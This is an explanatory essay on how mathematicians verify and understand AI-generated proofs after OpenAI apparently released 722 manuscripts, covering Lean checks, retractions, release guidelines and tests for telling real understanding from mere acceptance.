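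A published Lean proof is better evidence than a developer's word because anyone can run it. Someone still has to run it and compare the formal statement with the claim. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families with prominent problems and initially labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the main result, two of them after only a partial inspection. Xie used AI readings of the manuscripts and did not run any of the Lean proofs. The repository's catalogue listed their review status as "unchecked".

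Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 of the manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. The count of seven reflects one person's opinion of relevance, which proof assistants cannot judge.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The withdrawals don't give an error rate, because nobody has checked all the remaining manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain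 errors, possibly serious ones.

Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The episode is evidence that people outside the company understood the manuscripts only if outsiders found the error. In that case, at least some of them could follow the argument well enough to see within a day where it failed.

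Readers also need to know how OpenAI chose the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 families covers one problem, they make up about 9% of that total. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, it is hard to tell how often the model is wrong when it claims success, and therefore how much to trust a manuscript without a Lean proof.

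A Lean proof does not guarantee immediate acceptance. OpenAI says its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, in about 88 hours, then formalised and checked the proof in another 17. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, called the problem "apparently" solved but said the proof still needed analysis and verification. The institute's rules require a long deliberation, and it did not treat the Lean proof as a substitute for that.

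### What people have learned from AI-written proofs

Mathematicians disagree about how readable the October manuscripts are. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era, though people can be impressed by a theorem without learning from its proof.

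The amount of material is a problem even when it is well written. Some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages. A specialist who mastered one manuscript a week would need nearly 14 years to get through all 722. Hundreds of specialists could share the work, but each narrow subject has only a few of them.

Two comparisons of AI-written and human-written proofs suggest why people may find the AI-written ones hard to follow. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), AI-written proofs referred to more distant earlier results, with an average citation distance of 111.2, compared with 86.3 for human-written proofs. According to the paper, this probably makes them less readable, but the link has not been tested. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proofs contained more unnecessary intermediate claims. A randomly chosen OpenAI project would be more redundant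 than a human research project about 85% of the time. Most mathematicians do not read Lean code, so this is only indirect evidence about human understanding.

Some researchers have reworked arguments produced by language models so that people can learn from them. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) began with model-written proofs that had gaps, were overly technical and used "pseudo-intuitive expressions". Its authors rewrote the proofs before publishing and found that several of the ideas had appeared in earlier work. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), the first author already had a proof, and exploring alternatives with language models led to a much shorter one, which the authors checked and wrote up themselves. Finding prior sources or recognising a better structure takes more than accepting that a proof is correct.

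Xie reports that a lemma from one of the October manuscripts, about simplifying logical circuits, has been reused in a separate paper. The lemma originally supported a result for circuits three layers deep, and the new paper uses it to obtain a result for every fixed depth. If that proof holds up, the lemma is useful beyond its original setting. The reuse alone would not show that a person had understood the source manuscript, since an AI system did the first reading.

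### New rules for proofs nobody understands

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they chose to set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality, have accepted no limits on what they say in public. The group has not endorsed the October results.

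Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), start from the norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Papers that a mathematician fully understands should follow the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks. For papers "not yet understood by anybody", AGMAI asks laboratories to do the following:

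- write the proofs in ordinary mathematical style and cite earlier work that contains the same ideas
- formalise the proofs as far as possible
- disclose the model, the prompts and how many comparable problems it failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing it

This keeps human understanding as a requirement but lets it come after publication. OpenAI had gone further in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness and said the model had generated the arguments. Under the traditional norm, people who take responsibility for a proof also have to understand it.

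Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend placing less value on being first to prove a result, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. They want departments to give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. They also insist that authors remain responsible for their claims even after a machine has checked them.

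Changing academic credit on these grounds would be revision, because others can check whether AI tools really make first proofs easy to produce. But neither group can make a journal or a hiring committee adopt its recommendations. It would be drift if journals stopped asking for clear explanations merely because they were receiving so many obscure manuscripts.

### Telling understanding from acceptance

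Several observations could show whether mathematicians are learning from the manuscripts or only getting used to them.

| What to observe | If mathematicians understand more | If they have only come to accept the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| New research | They solve other problems with the methods, without AI help | They cite the theorems but can't use the methods elsewhere |
| Talks | Speakers answer questions that the manuscript doesn't cover | Speakers refer such questions to the manuscript or the model |
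| Rewriting | They shorten proofs and find assumptions that a theorem doesn't need | They leave the proofs as the model wrote them |
| Planted errors | They find a changed sign more often than they used to | They approve sound and altered proofs alike |
| Old submissions | They still object to obscure writing that they once rejected | They now accept it and can't say why |

Researchers could also run a forecasting test like the one for the chair reviewers on the results without Lean proofs. Mathematicians would predict whether each result will be formally proved or have a confirmed error. Those who had studied the manuscript should predict better than equally qualified colleagues who had read only its abstract. The researchers would have to leave unresolved claims out of the score, since the lack of a Lean proof doesn't make a claim false. They would also need to record any repairs, because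 someone might formalise a theorem by replacing the argument that readers had judged.

Citations alone would be hard to interpret, because mathematicians have long used theorems whose proofs they have not read. A person who builds on a Lean-checked result may only need to know that it is true, and she can still want somebody to explain it.

A clearer warning would be if people increasingly trusted manuscripts without Lean proofs just because others from the same model had passed Lean's checks. That trust could be reasonable if someone checked a random sample of the unformalised results and found nearly all of them correct. It would be much less reasonable if the formalised results were mainly the easiest to formalise, since the harder proofs might contain more errors.
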